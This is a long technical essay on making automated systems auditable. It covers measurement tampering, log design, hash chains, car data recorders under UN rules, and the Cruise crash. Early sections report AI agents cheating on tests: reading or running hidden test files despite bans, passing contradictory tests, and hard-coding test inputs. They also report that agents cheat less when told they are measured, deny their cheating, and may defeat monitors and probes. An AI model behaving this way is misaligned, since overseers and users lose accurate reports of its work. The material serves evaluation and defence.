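The first column probably overstates cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 openly reported that it had read the tests. The second column is the most realistic, because a designer cannot name a weakness nobody has found yet. Even under an explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran files from the folder, reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading them. File permissions would have blocked both reading and running the files.

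Roth and colleagues also ran every model except Gemini on two other benchmarks, and the rate of cheating, like that of false success, depended heavily on the benchmark. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. The models did so in 78% to 100% of tasks. On *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), they cheated in at most 2% of tasks.

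### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC gives a counterexample to each of several proposed remedies. It claims that these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. The last row of the table draws on Redwood's experiment instead.

| Remedy | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| More sensors | The tampering may miss one | The AI searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds |
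| Held-out sensors, which the AI never trains to predict | Their readings may contradict the others | The AI infers where they are from the owners' past choices, and a human simulator takes them into account |
| Predicted readings for sensors that nobody installed | People can examine many more views | The AI has trained only on real sensors, so its predictions for imaginary ones may be meaningless |
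| Checks designed by another AI | It may suggest an X-ray that shows an empty vault | The tampering also affects the equipment that records the check |
| Comparison with visible tampering | Hidden and visible tampering may begin with the same steps | Any small change to the hidden version results in no tampering at all, so there is nothing to compare |
| Probes of internal activity | The AI's predictions may depend on knowing about the tampering | The probe learns a different signal that matches the truth only in cases people can check |

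A check designed by an AI could also create the evidence of tampering it is supposed to detect. Owners might therefore call a vault suspicious only if a short series of actions exposes tampering. In ARC's example, tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A simple 200-step attempt takes 10 steps to expose, far fewer than the 200 needed to tamper with a clean vault from scratch. But a 3,100-step attempt takes 300 steps to expose, so the heavily tampered vault looks safer than the clean one.

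On the stories in Redwood's data, probes trained only on trusted cases failed, ranking fake positives above real ones more often than not. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues later made progress on a related problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the methods that worked best needed no access to the models' internal activity. The researchers wrote the opening words of a reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued the text. They could tell whether a method had found the secret because they had planted it, whereas the vault's owners have no known answer to check against.

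Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with manual review of transcripts.

Held-out measurements have had mixed results on software. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might sort records, while a hidden one sorts, groups and filters them together. The score is

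gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, because a program whose features work separately but fail together may simply have bugs, and weaker models had larger gaps. In either case, passing the visible tests misled the user about how well the program worked.

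Gabor and colleagues, by contrast, found that hidden tests added very little, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. They used a benchmark of short coding exercises, where a judge can read the whole solution and there are few features to combine. Hidden tests are probably more useful when the work is too large for a judge to read in full.

### Where tampering matters in practice

One view is that tampering is a practical problem only where people could otherwise measure the outcome well. If nobody can tell whether a research plan is good, the AI's owners cannot trust a favourable score even if the AI never tampers, so detecting tampering would gain them little. Roger and colleagues describe an AI that does safety research using intuitions that people cannot check, and concede that a perfect tampering detector would not reveal whether the AI was withholding good work.

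Their reply is that many tasks have concrete short-term outcomes that are easy to measure. A power plant's electricity meters are reliable as long as the AI does not alter them, so detecting tampering would prevent most failures of oversight there. It would not be enough where a single undetected action could be catastrophic. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify. This is consistent with the reply, because the harm can be greatest where detecting tampering helps least. The level in a water tank is easy to measure, so its owner can do a great deal to check the system.

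### Keeping measurements out of reach

The owner should first remove the controller's permission to recalibrate the sensors. Temperature correction can run in a separate program, and the sensors' original signals can go directly to the evidence store. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for training a coding model. The system tests the model's submitted code in a separate environment, so the model's changes to its own workspace do not carry over to the tests. An AI judge then examines the solutions that pass, and those it classifies as successful hacks earn no reward.

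Blocking a controller's write access to sensor readings does not stop it from influencing them physically. If one sensor in a water tank sits under the inlet and reads too high while water flows in, the controller could learn to open the valve whenever the true level is low and a reading is about to count toward its evaluation. The owner would have to move the sensor to prevent this.

Some measurements should also stay out of training. The owner could install a float whose readings never affect the reward. If developers use the float to choose between versions of the controller, they are in effect training on it, only more slowly. METR raises a related concern that fewer visible faults in a future model could mean it has learned to evade detection. Once developers have trained the controller to fix a problem the float exposed, the owner needs a different measurement to find out whether the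 controller has improved or has learned to produce good float readings.

The controller should not be able to tell when someone is measuring it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The post calls its findings very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment. If the effect is general, announced inspections will make such a system look more honest than it is.

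### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose the controller completes 200 filling jobs a month across several tanks, and tampers with the readings in 10 of them. An inspector checks a random 5% of the jobs, which is 10, with a dipstick. The chance of missing every tampered job is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59

so the chance of catching at least one is about 41%. Larger samples do better.

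| Jobs inspected out of 200 | Chance of catching at least one of 10 tampered jobs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 51 | 95% |

If the tampering continues at the same rate, sampling 10 jobs a month for six months has about a 96% chance of catching at least one case, although up to 60 tampered jobs will have gone through by then. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every tampered job in the sample. If the inspector recognises only 80%, the chance of catching a case in any one month falls to about 34%. A clean sample of 10 is weak reassurance, because even if the controller had tampered with 51 of the 200 jobs, the sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

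Inspections can also remove the incentive to tamper during training. Suppose honest work earns the reward 80% of the time, and tampering always earns it unless an inspector catches it. If 5% of jobs are inspected, the penalty for tampering must be more than three times the reward for honest work to earn more on average. Because these inspections are part of the training, the owner also needs a separate sample of inspections whose results are never used in training.

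The sample should include jobs that look ordinary. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), evaluators first looked for cheating only in unusually high-scoring runs by OpenAI's o3. When they read every run in three groups of tasks, they found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and had not produced unusually high scores. The tank's inspector should choose jobs at random after the controller has reported them complete, and measure the water before the level can change. If the controller can find out in advance which jobs will be inspected, it can fill the tank correctly for those and tamper with the rest.

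## Designing logs that allow the records to be compared

A dipstick measurement can reveal a false sensor reading only if someone can find the reading it contradicts. In a badly designed plant, the inspector's notebook, the sensor data, the controller's records and the screen history are stored in four separate systems, each with its own clock and its own name for the same valve. Investigators then spend their first weeks working out which entries belong together.

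### The fields of an entry

To make records comparable, a log stores each reading, belief, command, display and check result as a separate entry with the same fields. Suppose the inlet valve receives an order to close at 14:00:00 but again sticks partly open, and an inspector dips the tank two minutes later.

| No. | Kind | Content | Time it describes | Time written | Source and version | Based on |
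|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Command | Inlet valve: close | 14:00:00 | 14:00:00 | Guard 1.4, at the controller's request | 500 (level reading) |
| 502 | Reading | Inflow: 40 litres/min | 14:00:09 | 14:00:09 | Flow meter, calibrated 3 June | None |
| 503 | Reading | Position switch: not closed | 14:00:09 | 14:00:09 | Switch on inlet valve | None |
| 504 | Belief | Inlet valve stuck: 98% | 14:00:09 | 14:00:10 | Estimator 2.1 | 501, 502, 503 |
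| 505 | Display | "INLET OPEN: ordered closed, water entering" | 14:00:10 | 14:00:10 | Display service 3.0 | 501, 502, 503 |
| 506 | Check result | Level: 2.04 m | 14:02:00 | 14:05:00 | Inspector, dipstick no. 2 | None |

The table has room for two times, but evidence that arrives late needs all four of the times described earlier, from measurement to awareness.

The dipstick entry lists nothing in the last column because the inspector measured the water without consulting the controller. If it listed entry 504, the check would not be independent. The column also shows when a piece of evidence first affected the system, which is the time of the earliest belief that lists it. If no later belief lists entry 506, the inspector's result never reached the estimator.

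With these fields, a short query can find every order to close that was followed 3 to 10 seconds later by a flow of more than 2 litres per minute. Designers should write a dozen such queries before they build the log, and run them on invented data. If a query fails because a field is missing, fixing that takes an afternoon at this stage, but nobody can add the field to the records of a flood that has already happened.

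To save space, many systems write a log entry only when a value changes. This suits the display, whose wording stays the same until the next change, but it is a bad rule for sensors. The original level sensor gave 1,200 identical readings in twenty minutes, which was the clue that it had frozen, and a log of changes would have kept only one of them.

### Clocks that disagree

An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose 20 parts per million, which is about 1.7 seconds a day or 12 seconds a week. Suppose the controller's clock is right and the flow meter's clock is 5 seconds slow. The controller orders the valve closed at 14:00:00 and the water stops at 14:00:07, but the meter records the stop at 14:00:02. From the log, the valve appears to have closed in 2 seconds, within its 3-second limit, although it took 7.

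Devices usually correct their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server. The device notes when it sends a request (t0) and when the answer arrives (t3). The server notes when it receives the request (t1) and when it replies (t2). If the messages take equally long in both directions, the server's clock is ahead by

offset = ((t1 − t0) + (t2 − t3)) / 2

Suppose the flow meter sends a request at 0.00 seconds by its own clock. The server receives it at 5.05 and replies at 5.06 by the server's clock, and the reply reaches the meter at 0.11 by the meter's clock. The server's clock is then ahead by an estimated (5.05 + 4.95) / 2, or 5.00 seconds. The two messages spent a total of 0.10 seconds in transit, so even if one direction took all of that time, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.05 seconds. That error is small enough for a valve that takes 3 seconds to close, but it may be too large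 for a car at 50 km/h, which travels about 70 cm in 0.05 seconds.

The log should record each clock correction and its size. A correction may set the clock back, so a later reading can have an earlier timestamp than the one before it. Entry numbers preserve the order in which one device wrote its entries, but not the order of entries from different devices. If two devices' clocks agree only to within 0.05 seconds, and the timestamps of a command on one and an alarm on the other are 0.03 seconds apart, investigators cannot tell from the timestamps which came first.

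### Versions

The same readings can lead to a different belief after a software update, so the log needs to record the version and settings of the estimator that produced each belief. A label such as "latest" won't identify the version a month later. A hash of the program file is better, because it changes whenever the file does. For an AI controller, the log also needs to record the model, its instructions and the sampling settings. An owner who rents a model over the internet cannot hash its weights, and has to record the vendor's version name and trust that it is accurate.

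The plant also has to keep the old software versions themselves. Investigators often want to rerun stored readings to see what the software would have done with a correct sensor, and for that they need the estimator that was in use at the time.

### Logs for developers and evidence for auditors

Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that companies confuse debugging with auditing when they mark some of their existing software logs "for compliance" and assume that is enough, as they often do. A developer reads a log to find a bug, usually soon after it appears and with the whole system available, whereas an auditor may have to establish what a system did, and on whose authority, years later and with only some of the records.

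| | Developer's log | Audit evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whatever message the programmer chose | The same fields in every record |
| Coverage | Each component writes its own | One record per decision, to which each enforcing component adds its result |
| Later changes | May leave no trace | A signature and a hash chain reveal them |
| Missing parts | The reader may not notice | Links show what is missing |

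Tallam designed the architecture for AI agents that work in a company's systems. Each record contains the whole chain of people and programs through which the agent received its authority. For the tank, the chain might run from the owner to the shift supervisor to the AI controller. If the record named only the controller, an investigator could not tell who had allowed it to operate the inlet. The record also contains the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the result from each component that enforced it, and links to related records. Besides "allow" and "deny", the decision can be to narrow the agent's permissions or alter its request.

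Incomplete records can still narrow down what may have happened. Suppose the log shows 2.00 m at 14:10 and then nothing until 14:20. A fully open valve raises the water by 6 cm per minute, so the level at 14:20 was at most 2.60 m if water can enter only through the inlet. If someone then recovers a reading of 2.05 m from 14:15, the limit falls to 2.35 m. Tallam requires that every reconstruction, like this one, never exclude something that happened and never become vaguer as records are added. It must also distinguish a missing record from a record that nothing happened.

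A test implementation met both conditions in all 1,000 of its synthetic workflows. This tested the design against its own definitions, and Tallam leaves a trial with live agents to future work.

The record has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, Tallam states that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the chain of authority, the action and the policy clauses, but the decision procedure also uses the session history, such as whether the agent opened a finance document earlier. The record has no field for that history, so an auditor would have to rebuild it from earlier records, which may be missing. Second, the record's "outcome" is what each enforcing component reported about its own part. In the tank example, the guard would report that it had set the valve register to 0, but the floor could still be wet. The result of a check on the physical state therefore needs its own entry.

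### A hash chain in three entries

In a *hash chain*, software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the water level in centimetres, and keeps the last three digits.

| Time | Level | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 200 | 7 × 0 + 200 = 200 | 200 |
| 14:10 | 220 | 7 × 200 + 220 = 1,620 | 620 |
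| 14:20 | 240 | 7 × 620 + 240 = 4,580 | 580 |

If someone later changes the 14:10 level to 200 to hide the rise, the hash for that entry should be 600, but the log still contains 620, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. A more careful forger would recalculate that hash and every later one. The chain would then be consistent but end in 440 instead of 580, and only someone who had kept the old final hash could detect the change.

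The plant should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its insurer. If it does so every hour, a forger with full access can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. The outside copy also protects against someone simply deleting the 14:20 entry, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain ending in 620.

The toy formula is easy to cheat. A forger who changes the 14:10 level to 200 and the 14:20 level to 380 still gets 580, though a reader would notice that 3.8 m is too high for a 3 m tank. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

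A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If the sensor had frozen and written 200 three times, the hashes would be 200, 600 and 400, and the chain would pass every test. It would also pass if someone had deliberately entered a false reading at the time, or if nobody had recorded an event. A hash chain limits the suspects to whoever could write the entry originally, which is why the earlier rules on write permissions matter so much.

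### How long to keep what

The longest time that a fault can go unnoticed is a good guide to how long to keep the log. If technicians calibrate the level sensors once a year, a sensor may drift unnoticed for most of that year. A plant that deletes readings after six months could not then correct about half of the affected ones. Readings from the tank take up so little space that the owner can keep them for as long as the tank is in use.

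Deletion also damages a hash chain, because verifying the chain requires every entry. Tallam notes that an organisation must either keep enough of the cryptographic proofs to replace the deleted records, or accept a date before which nobody can verify that the records are complete. A common solution is to delete the content and keep its hash.

Keeping the hash of erased personal content can let someone recover that content. Suppose entry 505 included the name of the operator on duty, and the plant later has to erase it. Anyone with a staff list could hash each name in turn until one matched. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the content before hashing it, stores that number beside the content, and deletes both together.

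### The recorder in an automated car

Carmakers face a harder version of these choices, because cameras produce far more data than a water tank's sensors and film people who never agreed to it. Carmakers are also subject to the most detailed legal rules. A self-driving car may have no attentive human on board, so its driving system "could be the only witness" to a collision, according to SAE's engineering guideline *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021).

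The United Nations now has two parallel texts on automated driving systems (ADS). Both require a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. The texts have different legal effects:

- **UN Regulation 185** belongs to a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the draft in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such documents. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at about the end of January 2027. In early December 2026 that period was still running. Even after adoption, the Regulation does not bind a party that has objected.
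- **Global Technical Regulation 26** belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of such a text, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the DSSAD logs events and their times, such as someone switching the automated driving on or off, the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, or the system starting an emergency fallback. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, it also stores a series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

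That series must include camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The working group settled this late, with an April 2026 correction that entered "Mandatory" in a field the original table had left blank (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

Seven seconds of images would have been just enough in Tempe, where the Uber car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But images alone would not have explained the crash, because they could not have shown how the software's classifications changed. For that, investigators needed a record of the objects the software believed it had detected.

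In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed provisions on "detected objects" and on the precision of the data (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD*, 2026). Engineers should work from the binding list in the tables of Annex 8 to the Regulation, which has a counterpart in Annex 6 to the global text, rather than from that proposal or the spring drafts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the data recording specifications among the parts that changed before the June vote.

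A list of detected objects may also be hard to obtain from the newest designs. Some cars use a single AI model to turn camera images into driving decisions. Japan warned the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems offer limited visibility into their decisions and make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the model has no separate step for identifying objects, the recorder has no object list to save. The manufacturer could train the model to output a list as well, but someone would then have to show that the list is related to how the car drives. Similarly, someone would have to show that a language-model agent's stated reasoning is related to how it acts.

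### Labels for who claims what

Every field a recorder stores should identify the source of its information. Three of the terms used for the tank also apply directly to a car.

| Kind of state | Field in the car's log | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded state | Braking that the driving system requested | 6 m/s² |
| Belief | Object that the driving system detected | Pedestrian, 20 m ahead |
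| Sensor reading | Deceleration that the car's sensors measured | 3 m/s² |

In the example, the car braked half as hard as the driving system commanded. The brakes may have been faulty or the road icy, and in either case the investigator knows to look beyond the driving software. A single field called "deceleration" would have hidden the difference between the commanded and measured values. Software could flag that difference but could not explain it, because ice and worn brake pads give the same two numbers.

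Regulators also have to decide whether to require planning data, meaning the paths and manoeuvres that the system considered. There is a good case for leaving it out, because plans change many times a second and each manufacturer represents them differently, so a standard format would be difficult to agree on. Without planning data, though, some decisions are hard to explain. The Uber car, for example, held off braking for a second after it detected the danger, as it was designed to. A record of beliefs and commands would show a recognised hazard and no request to brake. The investigator would have to ask the manufacturer whether the delay was a design choice or a software fault.

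### Whether an image is the ground truth

An image is a sensor reading, with the same kinds of error as any other. Investigators who treat the images as the truth may therefore misjudge the car's other records.

Resolution limits what a camera recording can show. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 100° view, a person half a metre wide and 40 m away covers about 9 of them, which may be enough to show that someone was there but not which way they were looking. Low light can also blur the image. If the camera needs an exposure of a thirtieth of a second at dusk, a car at 50 km/h moves 46 cm while the shutter is open. In a conference talk, *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation*, Chen (2026) said that the resolution investigators need is still an open question, and listed lighting, weather, motion blur and speed among the factors that affect how clear the evidence is. Chen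 works for the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), a British organisation. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* explains that TRL's research formed part of the UK's contribution to the international talks on the recorder's data.

An image can also have the wrong timestamp. If a frame is stamped 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves nearly 3 m between the moment the camera took the image and the time in the log. An investigator who compares the image with the distance the driving system calculated may then blame the perception software for a clock error.

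The images are still the best check on the car's beliefs, because a person can look at them without relying on the car's classifier. But they are a poor check on the camera itself, because if mud covered half the lens, the investigator would miss the same things the software did. Radar data, a witness or footage from another car would be more independent of the camera.

### Objections from manufacturers

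The industry has accepted the UN texts as a whole. OICA, the international association of carmakers, expressed satisfaction with the drafts in March 2026. Its disagreements are about how much to record and when. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists papers that OICA submitted with CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, on the recording interval and the trigger for heavy vehicles.

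The two associations argued most plainly about cost in a related debate on event data recorders, which store a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, regardless of who or what is driving. Industry opposed raising the sampling rate from two to ten samples a second because of the implementation burden, while regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group chose ten. The regulators had the better argument, because a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 7 m between samples at the lower rate, more than the length of most cars, compared with 1.4 m at the higher rate.

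A more difficult dispute is over whether to record near misses. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed starting a recording whenever the *time to collision* became short, and CLEPA and OICA submitted a joint position on the idea, according to an index of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so an object 20 m away is 2 seconds from impact if the gap is closing at 10 m/s. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and recording them could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. By March 2026 the group had concluded that it still needed to clarify the concept and what it would contribute to safety.

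A trigger based on time to collision depends on the system's beliefs, because the car calculates the distance from what it has detected. If the software misses a pedestrian, it calculates no time to collision with them, and the recorder stores nothing about the near misses that matter most. A crash sensor responds to a physical event, but it may not respond to a light impact with a pedestrian. A recorder with both triggers would still miss cases where the car fails to detect someone and narrowly avoids hitting them. Recording random samples of ordinary driving would capture a few of those cases.

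### Storage and privacy

Limited storage is a weak reason not to keep 14 seconds of images. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second at 200 kilobytes each, and the car keeps overwriting all but the latest 7 seconds unless a trigger occurs. A 14-second recording of one incident then takes 28 megabytes per camera, while an hour of continuous recording would take 7.2 gigabytes.

The short loop also limits the intrusion on privacy, since the recorder discards the images of nearly everyone the car passes. But after a crash, the remaining images may show an injured person, a child on the pavement or the inside of a front garden. The UK government's *Safe use of automated lane keeping system ALKS* summarises an earlier consultation on motorway driving systems. Several respondents pointed out that DSSAD data could be personal data under data-protection law, and some found its ownership unclear.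 The most common view on access was that insurers should have it.

Legislators can protect privacy by leaving fields out of a log, but some of those fields may be needed to compare it with other records. The EU's rules for event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. This makes it hard to trace a driver, but it also makes it hard to match the recording with a phone log, traffic camera footage or data from a second car, which investigators of automated vehicles usually need to do.

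Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the DSSAD keeps the exact times, but data-protection rules limit who can see them. Investigators can retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, and the car's own display shows when automated driving was active. Keeping the times and restricting access to them is the better approach, provided that the system also logs each person who reads the data. BEA took a similar position on filming cockpit displays.

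### China and the EU's AI Act

China acted before the UN. Its mandatory national standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe therefore has to satisfy two sets of data definitions. It should map each field to its own signal definitions before assuming that one recorder can meet both.

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, but in much less detail. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a log that merged readings,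 beliefs and commands could arguably comply. These duties mostly do not apply to cars, which have their own approval rules.

These duties may apply to the water tank, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water. A controller that protects a public supply could qualify, but one that fills a tank for a single workshop probably would not. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, so a plant owner would need to check the amended text for the date in force. Either way, six months is too short a time to keep logs for a sensor that technicians calibrate once a year.

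## Reconstructing an incident and assigning responsibility

An investigator with comparable records must still use them in the right order, because a careless early step can destroy evidence needed for a later one. In the tank's original fault, the valve stuck partly open at 14:00, the level sensor froze at 2.0 m, and water ran over the rim from 14:50.

### The audit in order

1. **Secure the records.** Copy every storage device before anyone switches it on, compute a hash of each copy, and note who holds it. Start with records that the equipment will soon overwrite, such as looped video. Leave the faulty parts alone as well, because a technician who restarts the frozen sensor to see whether it works will probably clear the fault.
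2. **Align the clocks.** Find an event that several records captured, work out each clock's offset from it, and write every time as a range.
3. **Establish the physical state from sources outside the system.** The dipstick gave 2.4 m at 14:20. The water company's meter could confirm it. Raising the level by 40 cm in a tank with a floor area of 2 m² takes 800 litres, so the meter should have advanced by that much since 14:00 if nothing else in the building was using water.
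4. **Replay the readings and beliefs as they stood at the time.** At 14:30 the controller had only the frozen readings.
5. **Compare each pair of the five kinds of state**, and the commanded state with each of them. The table of disagreements at the start gives the likely fault for the main pairs.
6. **Name the first disagreement that mattered.**

A disagreement mattered if correcting it alone would have prevented the harm. The valve was due to shut within 3 seconds of the order and did not, so the commanded and physical states disagreed from 14:00:03. A working valve would have prevented the flood. The frozen sensor also mattered, because a correct reading would have revealed the rising water in time for someone to shut off the supply. The valve fault came first, but the audit should name both faults, because if the plant repairs only the valve, its operators will not notice the next time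 a valve sticks.

This test fails when two faults could each have caused the harm alone. If two inlets had stuck open and either would have flooded the building, correcting only one would not have prevented the flood, so neither fault would seem to matter. The investigator then has to test what would have happened if both had been corrected.

### Three replays that answer different questions

| Software | Data | Question it answers |
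|---|---|---|
| The version in use at the time | Only the evidence that had reached the system, in the order it arrived | Why did the system believe what it did? |
| The version in use at the time | The same, with the faulty readings corrected | Would a working sensor have prevented the harm? |
| A later version | The original evidence | Would the update handle this case? |

Only the first replay shows what happened. The investigator can test it by checking whether it reproduces the beliefs in the log. If the log has "closed, 97%" and the replay gives 80%, the replay is missing something, perhaps a setting or a message.

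Replaying an incident with later software is misleading because the replay can produce conclusions that were not available on the day. Suppose the developers respond to the flood by updating the estimator to detect a frozen sensor. A replay with the new version reports the fault at 14:01, so the operator appears to have ignored a warning that was never issued. Later data has the same effect, so the replay has to introduce the dipstick result at 15:01, its awareness time, rather than at 14:20.

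The other two replays also stop working after a certain point. Suppose the new controller shuts off the building's supply at 14:03. The readings recorded after that come from a tank that was still filling, so they don't show what would have happened after the shutoff. The investigator has to simulate the rest, and the result is a prediction.

Another weakness of replaying language-model agents is that the same context can produce different actions each time. If an agent deletes a file in 30 of 100 replays, deletion is a common outcome in that context, but the replays cannot show what made the agent delete the file in the original run rather than leave it.

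### Tests to run before anything goes wrong

The plant's owner can find out whether the records support an audit by causing small failures deliberately, with the water at a safe level.

| Test | How to run it | What the records should show | A common defect it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Replace the level signal with a constant 1.0 m while water runs in | Identical readings, a positive inflow and an alarm | The log keeps only changes, so the frozen readings vanish |
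| Delayed data | Hold back the flow meter's messages for five minutes | Separate times for measurement and awareness | The estimator seems to have ignored readings it did not have |
| False completion report | Leave grit in the valve and enter "valve repaired" | A claim, followed by a failed check | The software marks the valve as verified because of the report |
| Lost records | Remove an hour of the display log from a copy | A visible gap | An empty hour looks like an hour without messages |

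Someone who does not know which fault was introduced should then try to identify the first disagreement that mattered from the log. If they are right in all of 20 varied tests, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate for faults of this kind is below about 14%. This assurance is modest and does not cover faults that nobody thought of.

The tests also put false readings into the evidence store, so someone may later confuse a test with a real incident. To prevent this, the owner should list the false readings in a separate register, which the auditor opens only after giving an answer.

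### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). In a filing to a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities.

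The police let Cruise take the car back to its premises in exchange for a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Cruise therefore had sole control of the full data. Exponent relied on material from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. The published version of Exponent's report has many redactions.

Records of the same incident can use different clocks. Exponent measured every time from the moment the taxi touched the pedestrian, while Quinn Emanuel had to convert the timestamps on the company's chat messages from universal time, which was seven hours ahead of San Francisco. Even a careful timeline needs checking. In Exponent's summary, the other car's brake lights came on 0.1 seconds after that car hit the pedestrian, but in the detailed analysis they came on 0.1 seconds after she separated from it, about 1.7 seconds later than in the summary.

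Much of the reconstruction of the physical state comes from the taxi's own cameras. The best outside evidence of the dragging came from a contractor who took more than 100 photographs and videos at the scene. They showed a trail of blood, and the contractor reported blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi finally stopped.

The table combines Exponent's findings.

| Seconds from contact | Physical state | What the sensors captured | What the software inferred | What it ordered |
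|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph | The collision, on camera | Neither of them will enter the taxi's path | Keep driving |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 m from the point of contact | Her body, with intermittent tracking | No stable object | Keep driving |
| −0.25 | She lies in front of the taxi | Something in the lane | Occupied space ahead | Brake and steer right |
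| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Little on lidar (laser ranging) except a raised leg | An impact on the side | Continue braking |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops for less than 0.1 seconds with her underneath | Her feet and lower legs, on the left camera | Not yet in an acceptable place to stop | Pull over |
| 3.8 | The taxi is dragging her | Wheel slip | No person tracked | Continue |
| 5.8 | The same | One wheel turning out of step with the others | A fault in the vehicle | Stop |
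| 8.8 | The taxi is at rest | Her legs, still on camera | No person tracked | None |

The first disagreement between the software's beliefs and the physical state that mattered for the dragging was about the pedestrian's position. She was in front of the taxi, but the software placed her beside it. A side impact called for pulling over, whereas a frontal one would have called for an emergency stop. The software also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian. This is the most obvious error, but it made no difference to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, whether or not it had a label.

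Exponent names this mistake as the root cause and a map error as a contributing factor. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was meant to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. According to Exponent, correcting either error alone should have kept the taxi still, so both mattered by the test above. The map error came first, since it existed before the taxi reached the junction. Calling one of them the "root" cause matters for responsibility because different people may maintain the map and the collision software.

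Drawing on the same two reports, Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that once the software lost track of a pedestrian who had been hit a few feet away, that by itself should have required a remote operator's approval before the taxi moved. Instead, the taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. An approval rule would have worked despite both errors.

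### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

An organisation can also receive evidence before it becomes aware of it. The taxi's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only when all the car's other data had uploaded, at 6:28 a.m. The contractor's photographs were in the incident database by 2:23 a.m. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., from an engineer who had worked it out from other technical data. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been informed before that day's meetings with regulators.

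| Time | Audience | What Cruise communicated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, into the afternoon | Journalists | The taxi came to a complete stop immediately after the impact |
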